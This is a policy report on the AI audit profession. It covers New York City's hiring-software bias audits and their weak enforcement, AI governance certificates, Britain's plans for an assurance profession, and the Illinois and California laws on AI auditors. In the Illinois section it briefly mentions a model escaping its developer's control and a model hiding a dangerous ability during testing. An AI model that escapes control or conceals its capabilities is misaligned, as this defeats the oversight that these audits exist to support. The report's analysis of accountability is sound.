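Local Law 144, New York City's law on hiring software, was the first to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems. The city passed it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law created demand for AI auditors before they had a licence, common training or an agreed standard of work, whereas PwC could at least follow the accounting profession's rules for examining evidence when it assessed Facebook's privacy programme. Employers published few audits, and many of those were poor. A profession could have prevented some of these problems, but not those caused by the law's scope or weak enforcement.

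### Who needs an audit

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains it in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). The law covers employers and employment agencies that use software to assess people for a job at a New York City office, including remote jobs attached to that office. It applies to the first screening of applications as well as the final choice. It doesn't apply when a recruiter uses software to search a bank of CVs for people to approach, because those people haven't applied.

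The software must also "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, software does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If the score counts for 40% of a decision and an interview for 60%, the employer needs no audit.

A covered employer must have had the software audited within the past year. It must publish a summary on its website with the source of the data, the number of applicants and the results for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. It must also tell candidates living in the city about the software at least ten business days before using it. The audit doesn't have to cover age or disability.

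The auditor can't work for the employer or the software's vendor, have a significant financial interest in either, or have helped to develop, distribute or use the software. The law requires no qualification, and the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection keeps no list of approved auditors.

### How to calculate the impact ratio

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 60 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 60% and 40%. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, so it is 1.0 for men and 0.40 ÷ 0.60 = 0.67 for women.

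Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a selection method may be discriminatory. The software would have had to advance 48 women to reach 0.8. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish the 0.67, but it sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the employer to stop using the software. Without a pass mark, the bias audit is closer to an evaluation. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a rejected applicant's lawyer could use the published figure.

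When software scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. But employers rarely interview half of all applicants. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median. The women's share divided by the men's is 1.0, which shows no disparity. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, then 15% of the men and 5% of the women get interviews, and the ratio is 0.33. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) criticises the use of the median for this reason and recommends measuring disparities at every point in the range of scores.

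### Why a missing audit doesn't prove a breach

For the study *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 students at Cornell University searched for the audits in autumn 2023 as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit. The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or restaurants.

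The search can't show whether the roughly 95% of employers with no visible audit broke the law. An employer might not use such software, or might have decided that its software falls outside the law. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have an audit that it chose not to publish, or one that the students couldn't find. It might also have sent its notices by email, which the law allows. Some of these are breaches and some are not, and an outsider can't tell which applies, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

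They also wrote to the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City but still used it elsewhere. Its New York applicants may have benefited, but nobody knows whether the people who replaced the software were less biased.

The main cause of null compliance is the test of whether software "substantially assists" a decision. Two employers can use the same software, and only the one that gives the score more weight needs an audit. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 46 public comments on the city's proposed rules and found that civil-society groups frequently asked the city to drop this test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Software companies and other industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city did.

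The law also gives employers a reason to hide bad results. The maximum penalty of $1,500 a day is $547,500 a year if the city counts one violation per day, while a discrimination case can cost much more. The published results fit this. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the Cornell collection were below 0.8, although auditors had said in interviews that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fell below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer had removed a report with low ratios from its website before the Cornell search began.

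Gerchick and colleagues later spent hundreds of hours gathering every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and found reports from only about 2% of the Fortune 500. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The contrast with the Cornell result is smaller than it seems, because the reports in the Cornell study contained about 30 ratios each and a single ratio below 0.8 puts an audit in the 53%. Some employers evidently did publish unfavourable results, but neither collection can show what the unpublished audits contained.

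Better auditors couldn't have solved any of these problems. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it never hires an auditor, and an auditor can't make a client publish a report. The city would have to define the software by what it does, require employers to file their audits in a public register, and probably set a minimum ratio, as Wright and colleagues recommend.

### What the city missed

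The city did little to enforce even the duties that clearly applied. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The law firm DLA Piper reports in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) that the review called enforcement "ineffective".

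DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received only two in those two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post for businesses. When the Comptroller's staff made 12 test calls to the city's helpline, only three reached the right place. But a working helpline wouldn't have produced many more complaints. DCWP asks people who complain to name the software and describe the notice they received, and an applicant whose employer gave no notice probably doesn't know software was involved. DCWP itself had trouble identifying breaches when employers disclosed nothing, according to the Comptroller's newsletter (reprinted in 100 Percent Bronx, 2025).

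The city agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these bias audits, so it benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement. Under the recommendations, DCWP would look for violations itself instead of waiting for complaints. That may be hard because, according to Wright and colleagues, the current law doesn't let DCWP open investigations on its own initiative or demand an employer's records.

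There is little sign yet of a change. In mid-2025, two years after enforcement began, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no action that DCWP had taken against an employer. An August 2026 briefing for employers from the Washington Legal Foundation still treated the Comptroller's review as the main development on the law, which suggests that no prominent fine had followed. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees. Illinois took a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it.

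Enforcement is also a job for government. The European regulators who fine companies under the GDPR have powers that no association of privacy professionals could give itself. Certificates in AI auditing wouldn't have helped DCWP find the other 16 cases unless the city had hired a certified auditor to look for them.

### What auditors had to decide for themselves

The remaining failures concern the audits that did take place. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024 and found little agreement on what an auditor was. Some auditors calculated the ratios and wrote the report. Others prepared companies for an audit, advised them on reducing bias, or certified that another firm had done an audit properly. Several combined these services.

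They disagreed most about independence. Some thought an auditor could also advise the client, and one said that working closely with clients on their data improved the audit. Others refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice. Two pointed out that American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Some employers had another department do the audit and called it independent, although DCWP's guidance rules out auditors who work for the employer.

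Money made it harder for firms to keep auditing separate from advising. Clients often began by asking whether an audit was worth the expense. Two interviewees said that broader advice on responsible AI was more lucrative than the audit, which a client might buy only once a year. A firm that hopes to sell this advice has a reason not to upset the client with its audit.

Auditors also struggled to get data. The law places its duties on the employer, but the vendor often holds the records, and some vendors refused to share them or cited confidentiality agreements. One auditor described the vendor as the only adversary in the process. The city gave almost no guidance on which records to include. The same auditor said that a firm acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some auditors guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid.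 One client had no data on sex and assumed that half its applicants were women.

The published audits have similar faults. When an employer has too few records, an auditor may use test data, and the city set no requirements for that data. Gerchick and colleagues found audits that generated the applicants' scores at random. Such scores will usually give similar results for every group, however the software treats real applicants. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate, as the rules require.

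Missing information was even more common. In 83% of audits, some applicants had not stated their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women. If none advanced, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 150, or 27%, and their impact ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.44. If all 50 advanced, the rate would be 90 out of 150, or 60%, and the ratio would be 1.0. The auditor would publish 0.67 in both cases, so readers could learn very little from it.

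Gerchick and colleagues applied similar limits to the real audits and calculated that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They acknowledge that these extremes are unlikely, and the share falls to 28% if the applicants with missing data resemble the others in race and sex. Yet one auditor announced that software had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing. The researchers found no published audit by that firm in which the software had failed.

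A profession could improve much of this by forbidding its members to invent applicants' characteristics, requiring them to state how far missing data might change each result, and deciding when advice to a client compromises an audit. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024), which draws on experience of auditing under the law, says that compliance auditing still lacks defined norms and standardised practices. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) notes that the city left it to auditors or a standards body to decide how to get access to a system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

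The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) counts the city's standardised calculation of impact ratios among the law's few successes. A spreadsheet can compute the ratio, so the auditor's expertise lies in judging whether the data are good enough to calculate it at all.

An auditor who finds a problem should be able to refuse to sign the audit. In New York City, the employer can then hire someone less careful, since anyone who meets the independence test may do the work. Professional standards would protect applicants only if employers had to use auditors bound by them. Some later American laws set rules for auditors.

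## Certificates for AI assurance and the British plan for a profession

New York City let employers hire any independent auditor, even one without training. Buyers of AI assurance can now look for certificates, which several organisations sell to auditors, governance managers and companies. The main ones certify that the holder knows AI governance, has trained in auditing or has sound company procedures. None requires holders to show they can assess a frontier model. Britain still sees certificates as one part of a future profession, and a government-backed consortium began preparing for that profession in June 2026.

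### Two certificates for people

The privacy association, IAPP, sells a certificate called AI Governance Professional (AIGP). According to IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026), the exam lasts three hours and has 100 multiple-choice questions, some based on case studies. They cover the basics of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, and the oversight of AI systems during development and use. Candidates need no earlier qualification or experience. In 2024 the exam cost $649 for members and $799 for non-members, according to IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook*.

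In one sample question, candidates choose whether the main purpose of an AI impact assessment is to understand a system's return on investment, its potential benefits and harms, the computing power it needs, or its design components. Someone who had never examined an AI system could answer correctly. In another question, candidates choose which three of five measures to track once a model is in use. This is closer to an auditor's work, but they only have to recognise useful measures, not use them to find faults.

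The American accreditation board that approved four of the IAPP's privacy certificates hasn't accredited the AIGP, though the IAPP says the exam follows the same policies. Lack of accreditation isn't unusual for a new certificate, since the IAPP's first privacy exam went without it for more than a decade.

People with the AIGP earned 26% more than those with no certificate, according to IAPP (2025). But in the same survey, people who had taken on extra digital governance duties earned 16% more than those who hadn't, so those duties may explain some of the gap. The IAPP's overall count of certificate holders doesn't show how many hold the AIGP.

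ISACA, the association for IT auditors and security staff, has stricter entry rules for its certificate, Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA). Candidates must already hold an active audit qualification, according to *How to get AAIA certified*. They can use ISACA's own Certified Information Systems Auditor title or, if they work in IT audit or advise on it, an accountancy or internal-audit qualification. *Why IT Auditors Need AAIA* lists the exam topics as AI governance and risk, AI operations, and AI auditing tools. Certificate holders must complete ten hours of AI training a year and follow ISACA's code of ethics.

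The entry rule is probably the most valuable part. An experienced auditor should know not to accept a client's guesses as data, but checking a client's records is a different skill from testing a model. An evaluator of a frontier model may have to decide whether a low score on a hacking test means that the model lacks the skill or that the test failed to bring it out. Neither association lists a practical test of this kind of judgment among its requirements.

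ISACA also sells AI certificates for security managers and risk specialists. It plans to add one for AI governance in early 2027, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026). ISACA will then compete directly with the IAPP.

### A certificate for the organisation

A company can seek certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the first international standard for AI management systems, published in December 2023. A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to run part of its business. The standard covers leadership, risk management, operational controls, performance evaluation and continual improvement, according to UKAS's *Artificial Intelligence Management Systems (AIMS)*.

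Tern, the fictional medical-software company, bought this type of certificate to show its customers. A clinic couldn't tell from it how many emergencies the software catches.

UKAS, Britain's national accreditation service, checks the certifying bodies. It applies ISO/IEC 17021-1, a general standard for bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 standard that adds requirements for technical competence in AI. BSI, Britain's national standards institution, was the first body to qualify and announced its accreditation on 17 November 2025 (BSI (2025)). ISOQAR had qualified by March 2026, according to Manufacturing Chemist's *ISOQAR among first UK bodies to gain UKAS accreditation* (2026), and LRQA has also qualified. In autumn 2025, seven bodies were close to accreditation and twelve more were working through their applications.

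Accredited certificates for individuals took longer. In its September 2025 roadmap for AI assurance, the UK government reported that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued one. That changed on 18 August 2026, when UKAS accredited two certificates from PECB, a training and certification company. One is for people who set up ISO/IEC 42001 management systems, and the other is for people who audit them. PECB (2026) overstates the certificates' scope when it refers to people "implementing and auditing AI systems", because the standard concerns the management of AI and a holder may never have tested a model.

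| Credential | Who holds it | What it attests |
|---|---|---|
| AIGP (IAPP) | A person | Knowledge of AI governance, law and standards |
| Advanced in AI Audit (ISACA) | A person with an audit qualification | Knowledge of AI risks, operations and audit tools |
| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor (PECB) | A person | Competence to audit AI management systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An organisation | A management system that meets the standard |
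| UKAS accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 | A certifying body | Competence and impartiality in issuing that certificate |

### Britain's market and its problems

The British government valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024, measured by what it added to the economy. It projected £18.8 billion by 2035 if businesses overcame the barriers to adopting AI, which would require growth of about 30% a year. In a later statement published by BCS, the chartered institute for IT, a director of the trade body techUK spoke of six-fold growth over a decade, or about 20% a year.

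Even the market's current size is uncertain. The roadmap gives a figure of more than 524 companies, but also an estimate of 161 assurance firms based in the UK, and doesn't reconcile the two. The larger number may include foreign companies or companies that mainly do something else.

The government identified four problems, starting with quality. Buyers can't easily tell whether a certificate or a tool is any good, and the technical standards for judging them are unfinished. The roadmap cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

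Assurance firms also struggle to find staff who understand machine learning, law and governance. Research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that firms mostly trained their own auditors because outside courses were expensive and of little practical use. It also found that people who audit governance need more skill in leadership and strategy, while those who assess systems need deeper technical knowledge, so a single exam would suit neither group well. A practitioner quoted in *Where will AI assurance skills come from?*, published by the accountants' institute ICAEW, said "There's no university course for this". She was learning partly from product demonstrations by companies selling software.

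Better training can't solve the problem of access to information. An assurance firm may need anything from a few policy documents to a model's inner workings, but clients may refuse to share confidential material or may not have kept the records. New York's auditors had similar trouble with software vendors. One technical remedy is a secure environment where outsiders can examine a system without exposing its secrets. The UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have tried this for AI evaluation. But a certificate doesn't give an auditor the right to use such an environment.

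The fourth problem is that AI models change quickly, while assurance firms have little commercial reason to invest in new ways of testing them. The government promised an £11 million fund, with a first round planned for spring 2026. The fund is about 1% of the market's estimated value in 2024.

### Why the government chose to certify people

The government compared three ways to raise quality: certifying or registering individual practitioners, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the firms that employ them. It didn't include certifying AI products, so even if the plan succeeds, it won't by itself give buyers a mark for a safe model.

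Certifying a process would mean, for example, approving a particular method for a bias audit. Every firm that used the method would then do much the same work. But approval can be expensive and slow. It took an average of six months to a year under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products. Assurance firms also combine methods differently for each client, and a certified method is hard to change when a better one appears. The government's main objection was that a certificate might lead people to think experts agreed on a method when they didn't.

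Accrediting assurance firms had a different drawback. Their services vary so much that the government thought it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them, and there were few standards to base the requirements on.

It concluded that professionalisation had the most potential in the near term. A certificate could help a good firm win business and give newcomers a recognised way into the field. But the government thought that immediately creating a regulated industry body and a professional standard "may be premature", because the market was too new, there was too little training to support a profession, and the boundaries with data science, cybersecurity and privacy were unclear. This seems right, since a professional body can't fairly expel someone for incompetent work until its members broadly agree on what competent work is.

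However, the government's objection to certifying processes applies to people too. If experts disagree about how to test a model for bias, an examiner can't mark a candidate's answer on it. The government decided to start with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills required, and to leave certificates until later. It suggested auditing as a possible first specialism because it considered auditing relatively mature, though the disagreements that Groves and colleagues found among New York's auditors suggest that it wasn't very mature.

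### The consortium launched in June 2026

The government gave this preparatory work to the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which BCS leads. The other core members are UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory, the Chartered Quality Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two independent experts. No AI developer is a core member, but techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

Several members stand to gain from the outcome. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals and would be an obvious candidate to run one. BSI sells AI audits and certificates, and UKAS accredits bodies such as BSI. Their experience makes them sensible choices, but they are unlikely to recommend fewer certificates.

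The consortium has five workstreams, each with something to produce in the first year.

| Workstream | First-year product |
|---|---|
| Skills and competencies | A framework of what practitioners need to know and do |
| Code of ethics and registration | A voluntary code and a process for registering practitioners |
| Information access | Requirements for the information that assurance work needs |
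| Data standards and international fit | Recommendations on which standards to adopt and how to align with other countries |
| Building the profession | A vision paper and recommendations for later steps |

A certificate after that would probably start with AI auditing, according to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). As of December 2026, the consortium is about halfway through its initial one-year term, and its first products aren't due until around June 2027. BCS's plan sets no earlier deadlines.

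The code of ethics could settle whom AI auditors owe their loyalty to, a question the privacy profession left open for its own members. It could require an auditor to report a serious danger to users even if the client objects. The auditor could then cite that rule when a client asked for a softer report.

A code also needs someone to enforce it. *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers*, from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, recommends regular checks of competence, public lists of members, a complaints process, published disciplinary decisions and, once insurers offer it, professional indemnity insurance for assurers. The consortium's list of first-year products includes registration but not complaints or discipline. Unlike California's registry, the register would be voluntary, so an auditor removed from it could keep working.

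### Who does the work now

None of these certificates existed in 2022, when Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini published *Who Audits the Auditors?*, a survey of algorithm auditing. More recent workforce studies mostly cover AI governance as a whole.

The largest of these is a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries, which the IAPP ran in spring 2024 and reported in *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Sentinella, Fuelle and colleagues, 2025). Only 10 of 671 respondents expected to need no additional AI governance staff in the next twelve months. Privacy teams had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, the same share as legal and compliance teams, while IT departments had it in 17%. The field is therefore growing partly out of the privacy profession, with the same people and often the same forms. Some organisations add questions about AI to their privacy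 assessments.

Where the privacy team was in charge, 67% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. This is weak evidence that privacy teams do the job well, because the respondents were rating themselves and answered before the Act came into force.

Casovan's *AI Governance Skills Framework* (September 2026) used the IAPP's surveys and job profiles published between January and July to sort AI governance work into eight types: assurance, policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk and legal. Many of the profiles had overlapping duties. In Abbott's terms, these occupations haven't yet settled who has jurisdiction over which tasks, so it is harder to decide what an exam should cover.

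The best recent evidence on assurance itself comes from 15 interviews by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American campaign group. The interviewees agreed that practitioners need technical knowledge, familiarity with the law and experience of managing risk, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should issue certificates.

### Whether certificates should come before standards

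Supporters of early certificates argue that a field can't wait for governments. IAPP's *The time to professionalize AI governance is now* claims that a professional workforce can put responsible governance into practice more nimbly than regulation and enforcement alone. The IAPP sells the training, but its history gives the argument some support. It launched its first privacy certificate fourteen years before the GDPR took effect, so when companies suddenly needed privacy staff, courses and exams were ready.

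techUK reports that investors already ask for evidence of good assurance before they put money into a company, and that insurers consider it when they decide what to cover. A certificate could help a small assurance firm without a famous name show investors and insurers that its staff are competent. A voluntary certificate also does less damage than a licence if the exam is badly designed, because good auditors can still work without it.

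Critics worry that buyers will read too much into certificates while standards are unsettled. In Britain, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023) warned that voluntary schemes might not yet be developed enough to establish trust. ISO/IEC 42001 was still awaiting approval at the time. It has since been published, which largely resolves the concern for management systems but not for tests of what a model does.

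Suppose two auditors with the same certificate test Tern's software. One writes clear messages such as "I have chest pain", and the software catches 98% of emergencies. The other writes rambling messages full of spelling mistakes, and it catches 89%. If no standard says what the messages should look like, both auditors have done acceptable work. Tern will prefer to publish the 98%. A clinic that might have asked how the auditor chose the messages may not bother once it sees her certificate.

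The privacy precedent also applies only partly to AI assurance. The 2004 exam tested knowledge of existing laws, so examiners could check answers against the text. Examiners in AI assurance can do the same for a question about the EU's AI Act, but not for one about how to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because experts haven't agreed on the answer.

Waiting for standards has its own drawbacks, and standards won't solve everything. Some practitioners told the Ada Lovelace Institute that standards in practice limited what an assurance process covered and could achieve. An auditor who checks only the items on a list will miss a danger that the list's writers didn't foresee.

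Competition from unqualified firms is another argument for acting early. When BSI announced its accreditation, it said firms were rushing to advertise AI audits and warned of a possible "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI benefits from this warning because it sells the accredited alternative, but New York's audits with randomly generated scores show that the concern is real. However, a loosely checked certificate would help buyers no more than TRUSTe's privacy seal did.

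The best compromise is probably to certify only skills that examiners can already test, and to name them precisely. The Ada Lovelace Institute recommends a separate track for each specialism. An auditor could then be certified in management systems but not in testing models, and a clinic could see the difference. A title as broad as "AI Governance Professional" doesn't help the clinic much. No certificate described here would show that someone can test frontier models, so a developer choosing an outside evaluator still has to judge candidates by the tests they have already designed and run.

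## American rules for outside AI auditors

From 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year. California has written rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. Its rules favor accountants over people who test models. Six companies have promised the White House to hire outside auditors by the end of 2026. These measures create work for auditors and limit some of their conflicts of interest, but none yet includes a test of competence, and no certificate yet shows that someone can do the work Illinois will require.

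### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The bill had passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but only Illinois added a compulsory audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, argued at the signing that governments had responded to cars, electricity and air travel by building safeguards, the Daily Herald reported.

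The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of each "large frontier developer". This is a company that has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A small laboratory with a very capable model is therefore exempt until its revenue passes the threshold. The audit duty starts 90 days after a company qualifies.

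The auditor mainly examines whether the developer has followed its own safety plan, which the Act calls a frontier AI framework. The developer must write, publish and comply with the plan, which has to explain how the developer manages "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of damage. Only three kinds of incident count: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime by a model with no meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

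The developer chooses the thresholds in its plan. For example, it might promise extra safeguards once a model correctly answers 60% of the questions on a virology test. If the model gets 55%, an auditor can check that staff ran the test properly and that managers saw the result before the launch. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether 60% was a sensible threshold, or whether the questions were closely related to building a weapon. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work as intended. That description is fair for procedures, but a developer could still get a clean report by perfectly following a weak plan.

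Facebook's assessor had a similar problem with criteria that the company wrote for itself. Illinois does better because the Act lists ten subjects that the plan must cover and the public can read the plan. But the required audit covers only one section of the Act. It doesn't directly test the duties to report serious incidents within 72 hours and to protect whistleblowers, which are in other sections.

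### Who may do the Illinois audit

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could therefore qualify by using specialist subcontractors. No state body approves auditors in advance, so the developer decides who is competent. The attorney general might later argue that a developer with an unqualified auditor never had the required audit, but by then the developer would already have published the report.

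Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants already call their rules for auditing financial statements "generally accepted auditing standards". Those rules cover planning, evidence and independence, but not how to tell whether a model hid an ability during a test. The FTC used similar wording in its orders to Google and Facebook.

Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest" or stop an auditor from taking a job with the developer afterwards. It also doesn't clearly stop the auditor from selling the developer other services, which was a source of conflict in New York's bias audits.

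In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". They co-founded an AI assurance company, so they would benefit from such a profession, but their account of who could do the audits is useful. Large accounting firms know how to audit a company against a written framework, but they still have to add expertise on frontier models to their methods. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually report on legal compliance. Many also have research relationships with the developers they would audit.

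The Act's ban covers only financial interests, not every relationship the column treats as forbidden. An unpaid research partnership may well be legal. A laboratory that earns much of its income from one developer is in a more difficult position, because the Act doesn't define when ordinary payment for services becomes a financial interest.

Malackowski and Malackowski compare the situation with 1894, when an insurance investigator opened a laboratory in Chicago to test electrical products that were burning down buildings. But that laboratory, which became Underwriters Laboratories, examined the products themselves, whereas the Illinois auditor mainly examines the company that makes the AI.

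### What the public and the state will see

The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. The developer can insist that the auditor read them on its premises and take no notes. The Act mentions "materials" but not access to the model, so an auditor who wants to repeat a test may first have to argue that the model counts as "materials".

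The audit report must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material departures and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the power to carry out the plan. The report identifies who did the audit and describes any conflicts of interest they had, their method and the kind of information they saw. The lead auditor must sign it.

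Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency-management agency. It may remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why. If the state asks for the report, the developer may still redact it. The FTC's 2019 order gave the commission much fuller access to the work of Facebook's assessor.

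A developer that skips the audit, fails to publish a required document or breaks its own safety plan faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act. The Act sets no penalty for the auditor, though a firm that signs a careless report risks its reputation and perhaps a claim from its client.

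A critical report could give the attorney general evidence that the developer broke its plan, even though the report is not itself a violation. Developers therefore have the same reason as Meta to prefer a lenient auditor.

### California's compulsory register

California regulated AI auditors before requiring audits. AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text of the law in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

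A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs for its AI to comply with state law. An evaluator who measures a model's hacking ability only for the developer's own use wouldn't normally need to register.

As of July 2026, no California law required an independent audit of an AI system, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI developers, would have required yearly audits, but the final law didn't. Early versions of bills on health-care AI and companion chatbots also included audit requirements that later versions left out.

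To register, an auditor must supply its contact details, a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits, any certificates it holds and a description of its services of up to 500 words. It must also file a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies and explains the basis for any claims about the accuracy of its methods. There is no exam or minimum experience, so this is compulsory registration rather than licensing. The state must publish a notice that it doesn't endorse the auditors on the register. But auditors must show their registration number in every advertisement, and some customers will probably take the number as a sign of quality.

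Registered auditors must use widely recognised industry standards, "to the extent appropriate standards are available", and keep their evidence for at least ten years. Their reports must state the audit's scope, results and supporting evidence, and suggest fixes for any deficiencies where appropriate. Reports must also disclose the audit's limits, including anything within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the data or access. New York City's rules require a narrower disclosure of how many people the calculations left out because their race or sex was unknown.

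### The ban that California dropped

AB 1405's independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois:

- An auditor can't have a financial, business, employment or other relationship with the client that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable payment for the audit is acceptable.
- An auditor can't review its own work, such as a control that it designed for the client.
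- Nobody can seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client while taking part in the audit.
- An auditing firm can't assign someone who, in the previous twelve months, worked for the client and had a material role in the subject of the audit.

An earlier version would also have barred an auditor from taking a job with the client for twelve months after the audit. In 2025 legislators were still tightening such rules. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* describes amendments that would "further restrict the revolving door between auditors and auditees". The final law removed the ban on later employment, so an auditor can now apply for a job with the client within days of signing a favourable report.

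The rule against negotiating during the audit prevents the most obvious abuse. It doesn't affect an auditor who quietly hopes for an offer, and frontier developers can pay far more than most assurance firms. But few people have the skills to audit a frontier developer, and a one-year ban might discourage some of them from becoming auditors. A ban limited to the people who led the audit would have discouraged fewer of them.

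The 2025 version that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined also banned auditors from knowingly making a material misrepresentation in a report. The final law has no separate ban, though its requirement that auditors exercise objective and impartial judgment should cover the same conduct.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website. The agency may investigate and, after giving the auditor notice and a chance to respond, remove it from the register, which would stop the firm from selling covered audits in California. The agency can also refer cases to the attorney general, but AB 1405 itself sets no fines. Auditors can't retaliate against employees who report their employer's breaches, which gives some protection to a junior auditor who reports that their firm softened a finding.

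### Accountants and model testers

California's law requires licensed accountants to register like everyone else, but deems them to meet its independence rules if they follow the state's accountancy law and the ethics code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). It also deems their reports sufficient on the same conditions, as long as each report addresses the required subject matter. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the AI law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates the complaint and reports back to the agency.

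There is a good argument for this arrangement. Accountants already need a licence, which a state board can revoke, and their professional code covers independence, competence and due care. A second set of rules might add paperwork without making accountants more honest. However, no comparable board oversees people who test AI models for a living.

But under the arrangement, accounting standards also count as an adequate guide to auditing AI. PwC followed the profession's standards at Facebook and still gave favourable opinions during the Cambridge Analytica affair. An accountant's licence shows that she understands evidence and independence, and the professional code forbids her to take on work she can't do competently, but neither shows that she knows how to find a dangerous ability in a model.

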